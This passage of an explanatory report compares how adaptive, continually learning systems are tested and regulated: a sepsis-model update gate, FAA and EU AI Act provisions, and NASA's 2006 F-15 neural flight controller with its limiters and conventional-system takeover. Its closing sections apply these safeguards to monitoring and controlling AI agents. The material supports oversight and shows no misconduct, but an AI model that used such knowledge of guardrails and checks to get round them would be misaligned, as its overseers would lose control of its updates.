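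The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version caught 72.3% of cases. A later one caught 70.2%, which was above the absolute minimum but too far below the first version, so AEGIS referred it for clinical review. After the researchers corrupted a large batch of data, the next version caught only 42.8%. AEGIS rejected that version and raised an alarm because the version in use was failing on the same batch.

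In this last case, the old version is no longer safe either, so blocking the update isn't enough. This can also happen to an AI agent if its work changes while its proposed updates keep failing the gate. The developer then needs another option, such as handing the work back to people.

The researchers designed these cases to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as intended but not how often they would catch real problems. They also tested the drift detector on real data from a second hospital. It flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from that hospital and gave no false alarms on batches from the first. However, it detects only changes in the patients' measurements, not changes in how those measurements relate to sepsis.

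Ordinary incident reporting can miss such changes too. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 adverse events involving AI devices and found the FDA's reporting system inadequate for judging the devices' safety. Makers report individual incidents, and a gradual decline in accuracy doesn't count as one.

### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A developer can test learned AI before use, much as it would other aircraft systems, though the FAA expects to need new test methods. The developer may retrain learned AI on data from real flights, but each new version must go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the AI can change.

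The FAA considers it impossible to approve each version of an AI that keeps learning, so developers would have to show that the learning itself is safe. It treats this as a research problem and suggests that new rules might require active monitoring or recurrent certification, similar to a pilot's repeated checks. For AI in general, the FAA wants to gain experience in lower-risk settings first, such as small drones and experimental aircraft.

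The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning similarly covers models that stay frozen after approval, but not those that keep learning in operation.

### NASA's learning flight controller

NASA had already flown a learning system by then. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes flights in 2006 in which a neural network learned in real time on a modified F-15 fighter. The network was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. To simulate damage, the flight computers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces. Pulling back on the stick then raised the nose only half as strongly as usual and made the aircraft roll.

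The network adjusted its weights 80 times a second. In simplified form, the learning rule was

d*W*/d*t* = −*G* × (*Z* × *B* + *L* × |*Z*| × *W*)

Here *W* is the weights, *Z* measures the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended motion, and *B* combines the network's inputs. *G* sets the speed of learning, and *L* pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't keep growing. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the design came with a mathematical proof that the errors and weights would stay within bounds.

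As a safeguard beyond the proof, the engineers ran the network on a separate processor and kept the conventional control system on four redundant computers. If the aircraft went outside set limits on speed, altitude, acceleration and other measurements, the conventional system took over.

They worried most that the network might suddenly move a control surface as far as it would go and hold it there. In simulation, the limits reacted to this too late. The conventional system took over at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

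Larson and colleagues therefore describe another safeguard, a floating limiter, which keeps the network's commands inside a moving window. Commands can change very quickly within the window, but the window itself moves slowly. If the commands keep moving in one direction, they reach the edge of the window, where the limiter slows them and signals the network to stop learning. If this continues for a fraction of a second, the conventional system takes over. In the simulated failure that had reached 10.5 g, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

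To test this, the engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the fault half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run put more than 80% of the design load limit on the airframe, they didn't fly that test unless further analysis cleared it. They were testing whether the aircraft could survive the worst command the network might give, so they didn't have to predict what the network would learn.

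### What happened in flight

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports mixed results from the flights. Two pilots flew the F-15 in formation with another aircraft and rated its handling on a ten-point scale, where lower is better. The learning network often improved control of the nose but didn't consistently improve the ratings. In two of the three simulated failures, one pilot experienced a side-to-side rolling oscillation and rated sideways control a 7. The other pilot had no such trouble with the same network and failures.

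To find out why, the researchers put the weights from the end of each flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft, stopped them from adapting, and changed some of them one at a time. This resembles probing a saved checkpoint with learning switched off. They found that one weight caused most of the unusual rolling response and that another could have corrected it.

A safeguard had kept the second weight from changing much. To stop the network from learning too much from small errors, the engineers had set it to ignore errors below a threshold, which they chose using a simulator. During the oscillation, the rolling errors stayed below that threshold, so the network never learned to correct them. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a lower threshold but note that it could make the network too sensitive.

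The pilots were learning too. Without the network, one pilot's ratings of the damaged aircraft improved from 6 and 5 on his first attempt to 3 and 3 on a later one. If he had used the network only on the later attempt, his own improvement could have been mistaken for an effect of the network. Tests of AI agents can have the same problem when users learn to work around an agent's mistakes.

The simulator was accurate. When Larson and colleagues replayed a pilot's recorded control movements in it, the simulated aircraft moved almost exactly as the real one had. But a replay can't show how a different pilot would have reacted or what the network would have learned from that pilot.

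### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, includes systems that learn after release in its definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act has two provisions specifically for high-risk systems that keep learning. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or credit decisions and some AI in regulated products.

Article 15 concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring system might favour one group of applicants and then learn from the resulting hires that this group is the most suitable. The provider must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible.

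Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but Afdideh and colleagues note that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still unclear and that the EU has no equivalent of the full US procedure.

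The definition has applied since February 2025, but as of December 2026 the two provisions have not taken effect. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Aircraft remain mainly under aviation law. The two provisions would usually not cover an ordinary coding or office assistant unless someone used it for a high-risk purpose.

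### Testing the learner, testing the change or forbidding learning

These approaches differ in what they test and in whether they allow learning in service.

| Approach | What is tested | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot checks | The person, repeatedly | Allowed |
| NASA's F-15 | The learning network in flight, and the limits around it | Allowed within the limits |
| FDA change plan | The procedure for making changes, then each update under that procedure | Possible, but marketed devices are generally locked |
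| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system and the changes planned in advance | Allowed, with a new assessment for substantial modifications |
| US and European aviation rules for AI | Each finished version | No established route to approval |
| Chinese medical device rules | Each locked version | Forbidden |

Cursor's retesting of Composer is closest to the FDA's plan, except that Cursor decided for itself what counted as passing. Such a plan would be harder to write for a general assistant. Patient-monitoring software has one job, and doctors can usually find out afterwards whether an alarm was justified. An office assistant does thousands of different tasks, many with no agreed right answer, and its developer can't list in advance everything it might learn.

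NASA's limits also worked because engineers could describe danger with a few measurements, such as acceleration and the load on the airframe, and because a trusted conventional system could take over within a fraction of a second. A guardrail can similarly limit an AI agent when the harm is easy to define, but if the agent is stopped after sending half of a batch of emails, no conventional system can safely finish the job.

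Pilot checks are the easiest to adapt to a general assistant because they don't require a list of planned changes or a backup system. But they were designed for people who change slowly and fail one at a time. An agent would need much more frequent checks, using situations it hasn't learned to expect. A bad lesson learned by one copy would also have to be kept from the others long enough to be caught by a check.
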